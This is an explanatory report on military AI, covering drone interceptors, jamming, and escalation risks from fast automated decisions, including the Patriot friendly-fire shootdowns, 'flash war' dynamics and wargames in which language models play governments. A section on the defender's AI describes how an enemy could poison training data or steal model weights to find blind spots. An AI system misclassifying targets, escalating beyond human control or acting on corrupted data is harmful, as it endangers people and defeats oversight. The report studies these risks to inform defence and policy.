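The Commission also named missile attacks. From September to November 2026, Ukraine intercepted 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or 8 per cent of those launched, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). Too few interceptors, too few launchers or too little warning could each explain such a low rate, so the rate alone doesn't show whether AI would help.

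### The last half-second

The Commission's argument is strongest for the final moments of an interception. An interceptor that chases a drone from behind must be faster than the drone. One that meets it head-on can be slower, but the gap between them closes much faster. Marc Lange, who tests such aircraft, gives the example of a Geran-4 at 400 km/h and an interceptor at 250 km/h. Their closing speed is 650 km/h, or about 180 metres a second, and the interceptor has to hit an area of roughly half a square metre. The last 90 metres between them close in half a second, which leaves a pilot on a video link almost no time to correct an error.

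On 8 December 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that an AI-guided interceptor had downed a Geran-5. The software has to detect and track the drone, predict where the two aircraft will meet and correct the interceptor's course in the final seconds. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) describes the required speed as currently impossible for a human operator. Here AI partly makes up for the interceptor's slower engine, which is more useful than speeding up a decision that is already quick.

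The result still comes from a single engagement. The developer, Perennial Autonomy, supplied the footage, and the announcements gave no date, place or number of failed attempts. Other results also rest on small samples. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, reports that one unit fired five Bars interceptors at five targets and hit them all. A weapon that hits 55 per cent of the time would do that in about one of every twenty sets of five shots.

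A person can still choose the target when AI guides the interceptor. One Ukrainian system automates 95 per cent of the interception, from launch to impact, but according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors*, an operator still selects the target and gives the command to engage. On the Zirka, a cheap interceptor that has downed a jet drone, the software detects, tracks and homes in on the target. *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the crew mostly manages the closing speed. A country that insists on a human in the loop can therefore use AI to steer interceptors when people would be too slow, as long as it detects the drone early enough for someone to approve the launch.

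### Why jamming fails without a radio link

A jammer transmits noise on a receiver's frequency so that the receiver cannot pick out the real signal. It can block an operator's commands to a remotely piloted drone or the video the drone sends back. It can also block the faint satellite signals that some drones use to navigate. A related technique, spoofing, replaces those signals with false ones.

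A drone that uses a camera to navigate and find its target doesn't depend on a radio signal that can be jammed. It compares the ground below with stored satellite images and uses motion sensors to track its position between matches. Kunertova notes that jamming autonomous drones works only if they communicate with one another to coordinate. Drones that use satellite navigation for part of the route are also vulnerable on that part. Drones can also avoid jamming without AI. Some in Ukraine trail a thin optical fibre that connects them to the pilot, who steers without radio.

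Jamming is still useful because most of Russia's long-range drones, including the Geran, use signals. Ukraine uses electronic warfare together with AI to push incoming drones into narrow corridors, where interceptors have a better chance of catching them. AI can also sort the signals that a jamming unit receives and suggest how to counter them, but this doesn't help against drones that have no link to jam.

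### Comparing the responses

Kunertova recommends a layered defence that combines passive radars, which detect targets without transmitting, with electronic warfare, directed energy and weapons close to the target. The European Parliament's resolution *Drones and new systems of warfare*, passed by 483 votes to 68, also urges layered, cost-effective defences that work with NATO's command systems. The layers fail in different conditions, and only some depend on AI.

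| Response | Most useful against | Main limit | Does it need AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted air defence | Large salvos with decoys | Sensors and ammunition | Yes; the gain is small against a few slow drones |
| Interceptor drones | Propeller drones | Speed, weather, pilots | Hardly for slow targets; yes for head-on hits on jets |
| Fighters and missiles | Jet drones | Stocks, repairs, cost | No |
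| Jamming | Drones that use radio or satellites | No effect without a signal | No, though AI can help |
| Directed energy | Swarms or single drones at short range | Power, range, weather | Not to do damage; it can help with aiming |
| Guns | Drones on final approach | Reach | Increasingly, to aim at fast targets |
| Nets | Small drones near a fixed site | Area covered | No |
| Deception | Drones that pick targets by camera | The attacker can retrain the software | No |
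| Dispersal | Any attack on concentrated forces | Cost and inconvenience | No |
| AI in cyber defence | Many intrusions at once | Errors, access to data | Yes for sorting at scale; no for basic precautions |

Directed-energy weapons attack the drone itself, so they also work against drones without a radio link. High-power microwaves can disable the electronics of several drones in an area, while a laser burns one at a time. Each shot is cheap and uses no ammunition, which would ease the 45-interceptor problem. Kunertova cautions that the weapons use a lot of power, have a short range and can damage friendly equipment, and that rain or fog weakens the beam.

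Air defenders are using guns again, now with computer aiming. More than a dozen AI-guided turrets stand near Kyiv. An industry expert quoted in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) says they put fragments in the path of a jet drone on its final approach. A turret does not have to catch the drone, but it protects only what is close by.

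Deception becomes more valuable as drones become more autonomous, because a drone that operates without radio has to rely on its camera, which a decoy can fool. Dispersal, the least technical measure on the list, means spreading fuel, aircraft or command posts across more sites so that each drone that gets through destroys less. It works however fast the attack is, and even before anyone has detected it, but it costs money and slows daily work.

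Ukraine has relied on several layers of defence against Russian drones. RUSI credits interceptor drones with 150 kills in one 800-drone salvo, while guns, helicopters, light aircraft and jets shot down others. Beyond the Latvian trials, allied counter-drone work provides less evidence. The Dutch F-35s over Poland dealt with a small group of drones without AI-enabled interceptors, but a few pilots could not have dealt with hundreds in one night.

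Cyber defence comes closest to the Commission's picture. A defender can copy software at almost no cost, so there is no equivalent of running out after 45 shots, and the limit is more often the time needed to notice and contain an intrusion. Classification models can search network traffic for faint signs of an intruder at a scale no team of analysts could match. But armed forces publish no count of intrusions stopped that could be compared with Ukraine's drone figures. Kunertova also expects disciplined routine security and resilient power supplies to keep many of the risks manageable, and neither depends on AI.

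### The defender's AI as a target

A defence that relies on AI gives an enemy more to attack. Kunertova divides these targets into data, algorithms, computing power and the people who work with them. The experts in her Atlantic Council study, which drew on interviews and a closed workshop, judged people the most vulnerable, followed by data and algorithms, and then computing power. Nobody has tested this ranking against a record of real attacks.

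People can fall for a message written to deceive them personally, accept a machine's answer because it fits what they already believe, or lose skills they no longer practise. Faster systems make the first two mistakes more harmful because colleagues have less time to notice them.

An enemy can corrupt the data from which a model learns, so that it fails to recognise certain objects, or mislead the sensors that feed it during a battle. Models also perform poorly on anything absent from their training data, which often comes from simulations or earlier wars. Russia alters its drones every few months, so models can fail in this way even without sabotage. The main danger to algorithms is theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because an enemy can then search for its blind spots. Computing power depends on imported chips, electricity, cooling and cables.

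The experts' list of likely attacks does not match their ranking of vulnerable parts. They expected an enemy to blind the sensors on reconnaissance aircraft and satellites, feed the algorithms misinformation that fits no pattern, damage undersea cables and spy inside suppliers' laboratories. Only the spying depends mainly on people, so a planner who spent money according to the vulnerability ranking alone would train staff well but leave cables exposed.

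Kunertova sees these as familiar kinds of weakness, since attackers have been stealing and corrupting data for decades. The consequences are greater when a headquarters depends on AI to know what is happening. Complex systems also fail without being attacked, so a crew whose screen suddenly shows nonsense may be unable to tell a fault from an attack. That uncertainty weakens the Commission's argument most in a crisis, when defenders have the least time to identify the cause.

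### Rehearsed backups

Kunertova recommends assuming that outages will happen and keeping a second way of passing information that people have practised using. She advises NATO against making a digital copy of every existing procedure. The priority should be ensuring that a warning still reaches the person who must act on it, by reconfigurable radio, by laser link or through a relay on a drone or balloon. Allies would have to map what each system depends on, so that the backup does not rely on the same power station or cable as the main system.

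Some of these measures are expensive or slow. Spreading data centres over several countries would require governments to align their laws on data standards and on detecting insider threats. Shielding electronics adds weight and reduces endurance, which is hard to accept on a drone chosen mainly for its low price. Other measures cost little, such as limiting the number of people who can access a model's weights and separating periods of training from operational use, which makes corrupted data easier to isolate.

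The study also recommends exercises with degraded sensors, ambiguous data and manipulated inputs, so that troops learn to question the software without becoming too slow to act. A backup procedure is of little use to a crew with 200 seconds to respond if they have never practised it.

Keeping enough trained crews to work without AI limits the damage if the software fails, but it gives up the staff savings that are part of the reason armies that struggle to recruit are buying AI. In the hypothetical attack by sixty drones, suppose AI lets the defenders cut their crews from four to two, and the software then fails as the salvo arrives. At 20 seconds per decision, two crews have time for 20 drones, and 40 get through, twice as many as before the defenders bought AI. If they had kept all four crews and trained them to work unaided, only 20 would get through.

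## How does pressure to decide faster cause escalation?

A defence must decide quickly enough to stop drones, but if it decides too quickly, it can fire at something that was never an attack. The government on the other side then has to work out, just as quickly, what the shot meant. *When Speed Kills* (2019), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, examines this danger, focusing on how autonomous weapons can operate faster and reduce human control over battlefield choices. The two are connected because a commander without enough time to make a choice is likely to hand it to someone or something quicker.

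### From a faster attack to a mistaken one

Suppose a NATO country expects 30 minutes' warning of a missile attack on its own missile launchers. It needs six minutes to launch its missiles before they are destroyed, so its decision window is 24 minutes. Reporting the warning to the defence minister takes four of those minutes, leaving 20 to check whether the attack is real.

The adversary then uses AI to choose targets and coordinate its launches. This shortens the preparations that the defender's satellites might have noticed, so the warning falls from 30 minutes to 15, even though the missiles fly no faster. Reporting and launching still take ten minutes, so halving the warning cuts the time left for checking by three quarters, from 20 minutes to five.

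The country can accept the shorter check, or it can delegate. Letting a local commander or a battery's software act without asking the minister saves the four minutes of reporting, but it also removes the step at which someone might have known that the two governments were in the middle of talks. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described an extreme case in CNAS's 2016 report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. A drone that picks its own targets could patrol a disputed area before any fighting, and whoever sent it would be delegating "potentially the decision to initiate hostilities itself". In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Scharre contrasted this with an order that soldiers can follow despite its vagueness: "You're allowed to use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war."

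If one side fires by mistake, the other side's sensors detect a real attack. Its officers can check carefully and confirm that the missiles exist, but their screens won't show that the launch was a mistake. Only a conversation between the governments could establish that, and five minutes is barely enough to get two leaders and their interpreters on the line. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) attributes the superpowers' success in keeping proxy wars from becoming direct ones partly to direct communication and having hours to make decisions.

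This chain can lead to escalation in four ways. A sensor can report an attack that isn't happening, a crew can trust software it should have doubted, two automated systems can react to each other and escalate, or a government can strike first because it fears the consequences of waiting.

### False alarms

Officers can identify most false alarms by comparing them with a second source. In an illustration with invented values, the chance of mistaking a false alarm for a real attack is 0.2 × exp(−t/10), where t is the number of minutes spent checking. Officers who do no checking believe one false alarm in five. Cutting the checking time from 20 minutes to five raises the chance of a mistake from 2.7 to 12.1 per cent.

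The difference grows as alarms repeat. If p is the chance of error for one alarm, the chance of at least one error in ten independent alarms is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, or about 24 per cent with 20 minutes of checking and about 73 per cent with five. Someone would still have to order a response before an error led to war, and nobody has measured how the chance of error actually changes with checking time. But the calculation shows that even if the risk of error looks tolerable on a single night, an error can become likely over a long crisis.

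Errors made by software may not be independent. Scharre points out in the CNAS study that copies of one program can all make exactly the same mistake, which thousands of people are very unlikely to do. If a single flaw produced all ten alarms and the software judged them identically, the chance of any error with five minutes of checking would fall back to 12.1 per cent. But when the software did err, it would get all ten wrong, and ten simultaneous warnings look much more like a real attack than one does.

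False warnings of nuclear attack reached both superpowers several times during the Cold War. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, list causes ranging from sunlight on clouds to training tapes loaded by accident. Staff had time to check the warnings because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours.

In the best-known case, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on watch in a bunker near Moscow in September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported five American missile launches. Petrov knew the system was new and didn't trust it. He also thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He called the ground radar stations, which had detected nothing. Although he put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, he told his superiors the system was malfunctioning.

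*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) overstates the danger when it treats a nuclear response as the likely outcome had Petrov passed the warning on. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and the officers above him would have had a few minutes to consult the same radars. The Soviet system also contained no AI. Scharre says that an automated system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers told it to. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that developers can train a modern language model to be cautious and to reason about why an attacker would send only five missiles. Her objection is fair, and it suggests that the independent radar check is the more useful part of the story. If software had merged the satellite and radar data into one confidence score, the officer on duty might never have seen that the two sources conflicted.

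Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that nuclear warning software would have hardly any real attacks to learn from. Drone defences can learn from Russia's attacks on Ukraine, but nobody has data on the opening hour of a Russian attack on NATO.

### Automation bias

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts to make its crews more vigilant after the shootdowns. Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or in automatic mode, with a human on the loop, where it fires unless an operator stops it.

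The system first classified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and a Patriot missile destroyed the aircraft. Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone readied them.

Radar interference later produced a false ballistic missile track. The battalion's tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the missile it fired locked onto a US Navy F-18.

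The Tornado case is ordinary automation bias, since the crew accepted a wrong classification. In the F-18 case, the tactical director either did not know or forgot what the software would do with the order. A human took the extra step without meaning to fire, so a rule that requires only a person's approval could have been formally satisfied.

Hawley had warned of such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, but the Army reduced Patriot crews' experience and training after the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, even with a person at the console. The general responsible for air defence training described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Faster attacks shorten that minute, and Horowitz expects time pressure to push people towards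 quick, intuitive judgements, which make them less likely to doubt what a screen shows.

More time does not always help, though. In the early 1980s the KGB used a computer program called VRYAN to track the balance of power and warn of an American surprise attack. Intelligence officers tended to feed it reports that matched their leaders' fears, its output then reinforced those fears, and the error built up over years. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) says automation bias contributed to the scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

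If a Patriot battery had mistakenly shot down a Russian reconnaissance plane near the Polish border during a crisis, Moscow would have had little reason to believe that radar interference was the cause. The actual shootdowns did not lead to escalation because they happened in a war that had already begun, and Britain was never going to retaliate against the United States. Two of the 11 Patriot engagements were mistaken, but that sample is too small to predict the error rate elsewhere.

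After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask first, so the order effectively made Patriot unusable. Iraq happened not to fire any more ballistic missiles.

### Interaction between automated systems

Two automated systems can keep raising each other's alert levels even if every sensor works and every crew is attentive. Suppose side A's software sets its alert level at 0.9 times the level it detects on side B, while B's software sets its level at 1.3 times A's. Neither rule looks reckless, and A's is restrained, but each round of responses multiplies both levels by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, so after 15 rounds they are more than ten times as high as at the start. The rules cause this escalation, but faster decisions leave less time to stop it. If people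 take ten minutes over each round, the 15 rounds take two and a half hours, which gives someone time to ask what is going on. At one second a round, they take 15 seconds, which is too short for anyone to intervene.

Something similar happened in commerce in 2011, when two booksellers' pricing algorithms reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed on Amazon for $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually intervened.

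In the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, trading algorithms amplified ordinary price movements until share indices collapsed. Automatic safeguards suspended high-speed trading, and the market soon recovered. Scharre used the crash as a model for what he called a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate faster than people can intervene. He warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that such a war would be disastrous.

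A supervisor who could intervene may also not understand what is happening. Scharre uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station as an example of tight coupling, in which a failure in one part of a system quickly spreads to the next. A minor fault developed into an accident in 13 seconds, but the operators needed two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open. Two opposing armies' systems would be even harder to understand, because nobody designed them to work together and, as Altmann and Sauer note, nobody can test their interaction before a conflict.

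The comparison with a stock market makes escalation seem both easier to stop and faster than it would be. A market has an authority that can suspend trading for everyone, but no such authority stands above Russia and NATO. Share prices can also recover, while deaths are permanent. Trading algorithms can exchange thousands of orders in the time a drone takes to cross a field, and missile batteries run out of ammunition. In a fight with physical weapons, one round of attack and response takes minutes or hours. Cyber operations come closer to the market's speed.

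The idea of a flash war does not depend on fully autonomous weapons. Three US officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), published a fictional history of a flash war that ends in a limited nuclear exchange between the United States and China, although neither side has deployed such weapons. Because it is fiction, it is evidence only that military professionals find the scenario plausible.

After the 2010 crash, stock exchanges introduced "circuit breakers" for individual shares, which halt trading when a price moves too far. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes a military equivalent that would automatically restrict AI systems when fighting passes a set intensity. Arms control experts similarly proposed to the NSCAI, the US commission on AI, that command systems include "tripwires" to block escalatory moves until a human approved them. Klare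 (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, reports that the commission adopted their recommendations in one form or another. But unlike an exchange's circuit breaker, which stops every trader at once, a military one would restrict only the side that installed it. Each side therefore has a strong reason not to install one unless its adversary does the same.

### The incentive to strike first

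A government may also attack without misreading anything, because it expects to lose its weapons if it waits. Suppose a country's losses would be 60 if it strikes first, 100 if the enemy does, and zero if neither attacks. A leader who wants only to minimise expected losses will strike once the chance of an enemy attack exceeds 60 per cent. If AI makes the enemy's first strike more damaging, raising the loss from 100 to 150, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. A leader who put the odds at 50/50, as Petrov did, would then attack rather than wait.

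For nuclear powers, the main question is whether enough weapons would survive a surprise attack for them to strike back (a second-strike capability). Horowitz describes how AI might threaten this capability, with drones keeping watch on mobile missile launchers and seabed sensors reporting submarines as they pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. He doubts that this would work well enough to tempt an attacker. A launcher can move between the report and the strike, monitoring even a narrow stretch of sea would take a very large number of sensors, and the defender would constantly be hiding its forces and deceiving those sensors.

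These practical obstacles matter less if leaders don't believe in them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack even if the fear were unjustified. So an American engineer's doubts that submarines can be tracked offer little protection unless the Russian navy shares them.

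Fast conventional warfare can create the same pressure. At a seminar summarised in NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz observed that fighting at machine speed can lead a country to win sooner but also to lose sooner. A government that fears defeat within hours might decide to launch nuclear weapons on warning, before anything has landed, or give commanders permission in advance to launch them. But Horowitz also said that nuclear planners have always had to allow for sudden conventional defeat, so they already have plans for making such decisions under pressure.

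### Why both sides might automate anyway

A government that understands all these dangers might still automate, because it cannot control what its rival does. In the game below, each side chooses whether to keep human review of decisions to use force. The payoffs are invented. Higher numbers are better, and side A's payoff is listed first.

| | B keeps human review | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human review | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
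| A automates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains by automating. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps review, and 2 instead of 1 if B automates. The same is true for B, so both automate and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both kept review. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, raised this problem when he asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

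Suppose that accidents reduce the payoff for automating alone from 4 to 2. If B keeps human review, A gets 3 by doing the same and only 2 by automating, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual automation is also stable, because each side gets 2 from it and would get only 1 by keeping review alone. The outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. If A thinks B will keep review with probability p, A's expected payoff from keeping review is 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. A gets 2 from automating whatever B does, so A should keep review if it thinks B is more likely than not to do so.

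These two versions of the game call for different agreements. In the version without serious accidents, each side gains by breaking its promise, so an agreement needs a way to detect cheating and a penalty that takes more than one point off the cheater's payoff. In the version with serious accidents, neither side wants to cheat as long as it trusts the other, so the agreement mainly has to give each side reason for that trust.

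Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which countries would share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy. This could work well between governments that already fear accidents, but it would do little to restrain one that still expects to gain an advantage.

Leaders act on the payoffs they expect, which may be wrong. Horowitz describes a "hype" period early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does. During that period, a defence ministry may expect a payoff of 4 when the true value is 2, so evidence of failed tests and accidents could do more to encourage restraint than a carefully worded treaty. Inspections would help less, because a Patriot battery looks the same in both modes and its crew can switch modes after the inspectors leave.

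Even without an agreement, countries can also make it safer to keep human review. If protected forces and rehearsed backups raise the payoff for being the only side to keep human review from 1 to 2.5, then keeping it is the better choice in the accident-prone version, whatever the rival does. This fits Horowitz's prediction that states confident in their second-strike capability will be less likely to use AI in dangerous ways.

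In War on the Rocks in 2019, the American strategists Lowther and McGiffin suggested that as attack times shrink, the United States might need an AI-based system to direct its strategic forces according to decisions made in advance. The United States, Britain, France and China have since said they will keep AI out of key decisions on nuclear weapons, but Horowitz does not list Russia among them.

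Countries can automate some decisions and leave others to people, so the choice is less stark than the game makes it look. For example, a country can let software steer its interceptors and still require a minister's approval for any strike on Russian territory.

### How AI could give time back

The strongest counterargument is that AI can speed up the work around a decision and leave more time for the decision itself. Horowitz argues that faster recognition of a missile launch could give leaders time for slower, more deliberate thought, and Scharre accepts that there is a legitimate case for this use. In the example of the 15-minute warning, suppose software cuts reporting and launching from ten minutes to four. That leaves 11 minutes for checking instead of five. The chance of believing a false alarm falls from 12.1 to 6.7 per cent, and the chance of at least one error in ten false alarms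 from 73 to about 50 per cent.

Better classification could also reduce the number of false alarms. If there were five false alarms instead of ten, the chance of at least one error with five minutes of checking would be 48 per cent. But a more sensitive sensor might raise more alarms, and the minutes saved are useful only if leaders spend them checking. Those minutes are also easily lost if the adversary uses similar software to cut the warning to nine minutes. The defenders would then have five minutes for checking again, and would need their software to get even that.

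The Soviet Union may have used automation to relieve this pressure in a much riskier way. Its Perimeter system was supposed to detect a nuclear attack and, if the General Staff did not respond, pass the authority to launch to lower-ranking officers. Former Soviet officers have said it was meant to let leaders wait when a warning was ambiguous, since retaliation would follow even if they died. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Letting leaders wait reduces the risk that they will launch on a false alarm, but such a system adds the risk that a fault in it will lead to a launch.

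AI might also help governments manage a crisis. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could supply better information, help monitor arms control agreements and avoid some of the emotions that distort human judgement. A government that could see, almost in real time, that enemy missile units were still in their barracks would have less reason to fear a surprise attack. But these benefits are mostly conjecture so far, and Rendall and colleagues also warn that AI makes deception easier.

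Other sceptics doubt that armed forces would behave as carelessly as the warnings assume. Horowitz notes that militaries want their systems to work and that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. *AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 report from the American defence research organisation CNA, finds that common fears about military AI ignore the wider planning and supervision around each weapon, and judges the real risk from those concerns to be low. However, it measures risk in civilian casualties and attacks on friendly forces, which leaves out the risk that a shot hits its intended target and still starts a war. The Patriot record also suggests that armies can want a system to work and still neglect the people who run it.

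Leaders may also care more about what an attack destroyed than about how fast it came or whether software chose the target. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The drones that Dutch pilots shot down over Poland in 2025 did not lead to a wider conflict either. Both cases involved human decisions, so they cannot show how a leader would react to a machine's mistake. Researchers have begun to explore that question in wargames.

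Low casualties can also encourage risk-taking. Altmann and Sauer argue that unmanned systems make it politically easier to use force, which would mean more incidents, even if each one is easier to defuse. The risk of casualties still matters when NATO members decide what an air defence battery with a human on the loop may fire at. If it may fire only at drones, a mistake will usually destroy a Russian machine, but if it may also fire at crewed aircraft, a mistake can kill a Russian pilot.

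## What do wargames and experiments show about AI and escalation?

No record exists of how governments behave when AI-enabled forces confront each other in a crisis, so researchers study hypothetical crises. In a wargame, people play commanders or leaders and decide what to do as events unfold. Some researchers use language models as the players so they can repeat the same crisis as often as they like. Others hold workshops and ask experts what they would expect. These methods can reveal unforeseen routes to war, but they cannot reliably estimate how likely a war is.

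### Escalation at machine speed

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) draws on a wargame set in a future Asia where China is the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. All four countries have AI and autonomous systems. In a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), lead author Yuna Wong said her team wanted to know whether forces that decide at machine speed can also escalate at machine speed.

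In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong says the machines escalated in ways that people hadn't expected and couldn't manage. Her team had speculated that robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. But the fighting killed people, and Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that".

Players also changed the autonomous settings on their systems to show resolve. A government could do the same by switching its air defence batteries to automatic mode, in effect warning that it might not stop the next shot. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, as reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. But changing the settings works as a signal only if the other side notices. RAND also expects machines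 to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that a side wants to de-escalate.

RAND calls the study exploratory. Its evidence comes from one wargame in which every side had autonomous systems, with no slower version for comparison. The people running a wargame also have to decide how its machines behave, either through rules or case by case. If they assume that an autonomous ship returns fire within seconds, they build part of the result into the game. The game is good evidence that machine speed can surprise players, but it provides little evidence of how often that would happen.

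### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran the same crisis seven times, varying only whether the aircraft that was shot down had a crew. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to teams of three to five. Each team acted as a US military planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia has shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three were told that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

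None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. There are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven, so if the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance, or about 3 per cent, that the three teams choosing strikes were the three that lost a crew. Seven games are very few, but chance is an unlikely explanation for this split.

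The discussions help explain this. Participants joked about the lost drone, with one asking where to bury the survivors, and one team agreed that it was not going to war over a Predator. They still wanted to discourage further attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. After a crew was lost, an Army colonel said "the gloves are off". Even then, the teams looked for limited targets. One considered destroying a whole company of missile sites but chose a single launcher site, which it planned to hit from friendly airspace.

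Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar scenario. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike, and on average chose milder ones when the aircraft was a drone. Real events in 2015 followed the same pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

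The games had no opposing team, so they measured the first retaliation but not whether the crisis then escalated. The players were military planners, and a president may worry more about public opinion. The main limitation for the debate about AI is that the drone was remotely piloted, so the experiment tested only the absence of a crew on board. Leaders would probably show similar restraint after losing an autonomous drone, which has no crew on board either, but the experiment doesn't show how they would react if an autonomous system had fired the missile.

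Restraint after each incident can also encourage more incidents. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected little retaliation. His later book, *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025), argues that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. Whether drones raise or lower the overall risk of war depends on which effect is larger. Nobody has measured the real figures, but invented ones can illustrate the point. If ten incidents a year involve crewed aircraft and each has a 2 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance of at least one war that year is about 18 per cent. If drones halve the chance per incident but triple the number of incidents, it rises to about 26 per cent.

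There are few agreed rules for handling incidents that involve uncrewed vessels and aircraft. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS who organised a wargame about uncrewed forces, argues that the existing rules for ships and aircraft are inadequate (Breaking Defense, 2024). Some require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as posting lookouts, and others cover only crewed vessels and aircraft.

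### Reacting to effects or to means

A government can judge an attack by its effects or by the means used. Suppose a strike on a Baltic fuel depot kills five people. A government that judges by effects will respond the same way whether the weapon was a cruise missile, a remotely piloted drone or a drone that picked its own target. One that judges by means will treat some kinds of weapon as more serious than others, even if they do the same damage. Most governments judge by means where nuclear weapons are concerned. If they came to see AI the same way, using it could cross a threshold by itself.

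Kunertova's Atlantic Council study put this question to policy experts and academics at its workshop in Washington. In the scenario, AI-enabled drones attack the Baltic region in large enough numbers to saturate its defences. The participants discussed seven responses:

- diplomatic action
- economic sanctions
- a cyberattack
- a conventional strike
- electronic warfare
- directed-energy weapons
- a nuclear weapon designed to produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that disables electronics

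They tended to put diplomacy and electronic warfare first, often together, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed energy. They regarded sanctions as a slower tool. They considered the nuclear option the least likely and the most escalatory, and agreed that using it over NATO territory would be unacceptable. They objected partly because it would set a precedent and encourage other countries to acquire nuclear weapons.

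The workshop concluded that escalation depends on the target, physical damage and casualties, and that using AI is not escalatory in itself. Participants considered nearby enemy troops more escalatory than an AI-powered swarm. But Kunertova also reports that AI's speed and opacity can make inadvertent escalation more likely, and that an attacker could exploit the confusion by claiming to have lost control of its drones.

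This was expert judgement, and Kunertova describes no scenario in which the same attack came from drones without AI. The participants may well be right that AI made no difference, but they didn't test it. Their ranking also combines how escalatory a response would be with how soon NATO should use it. Electronic warfare may have come near the top because it works quickly and its effects are reversible.

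The experts also met in Washington, and a Western panel can only guess at Moscow's threshold, which may be the one that matters in a Baltic crisis. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly includes drones among the "aerospace attacks" that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. At least on paper, then, Russia reacts to the type of weapon used as well as its effects.

Lin-Greenberg's survey also complicates the workshop's conclusion. Some of the officers read that the pilot of the crewed aircraft had survived and been rescued. Neither that attack nor the attack on the drone had killed anyone, but the officers still chose stronger responses to the attack on the crewed aircraft. Casualties were therefore only part of the reason. The officers also seem to have cared about what kind of target the enemy was willing to attack.

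### Language models as advisers and players

Armed forces are more likely to use language models for advice than to let them fire weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) gives the example of an officer at the US military's European headquarters who enters data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. Simulations in which models play governments are a rough test of the advice such an officer might get.

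Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early wargame with language models. In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Each country chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Another language model described the consequences. The five models they tested included GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2.

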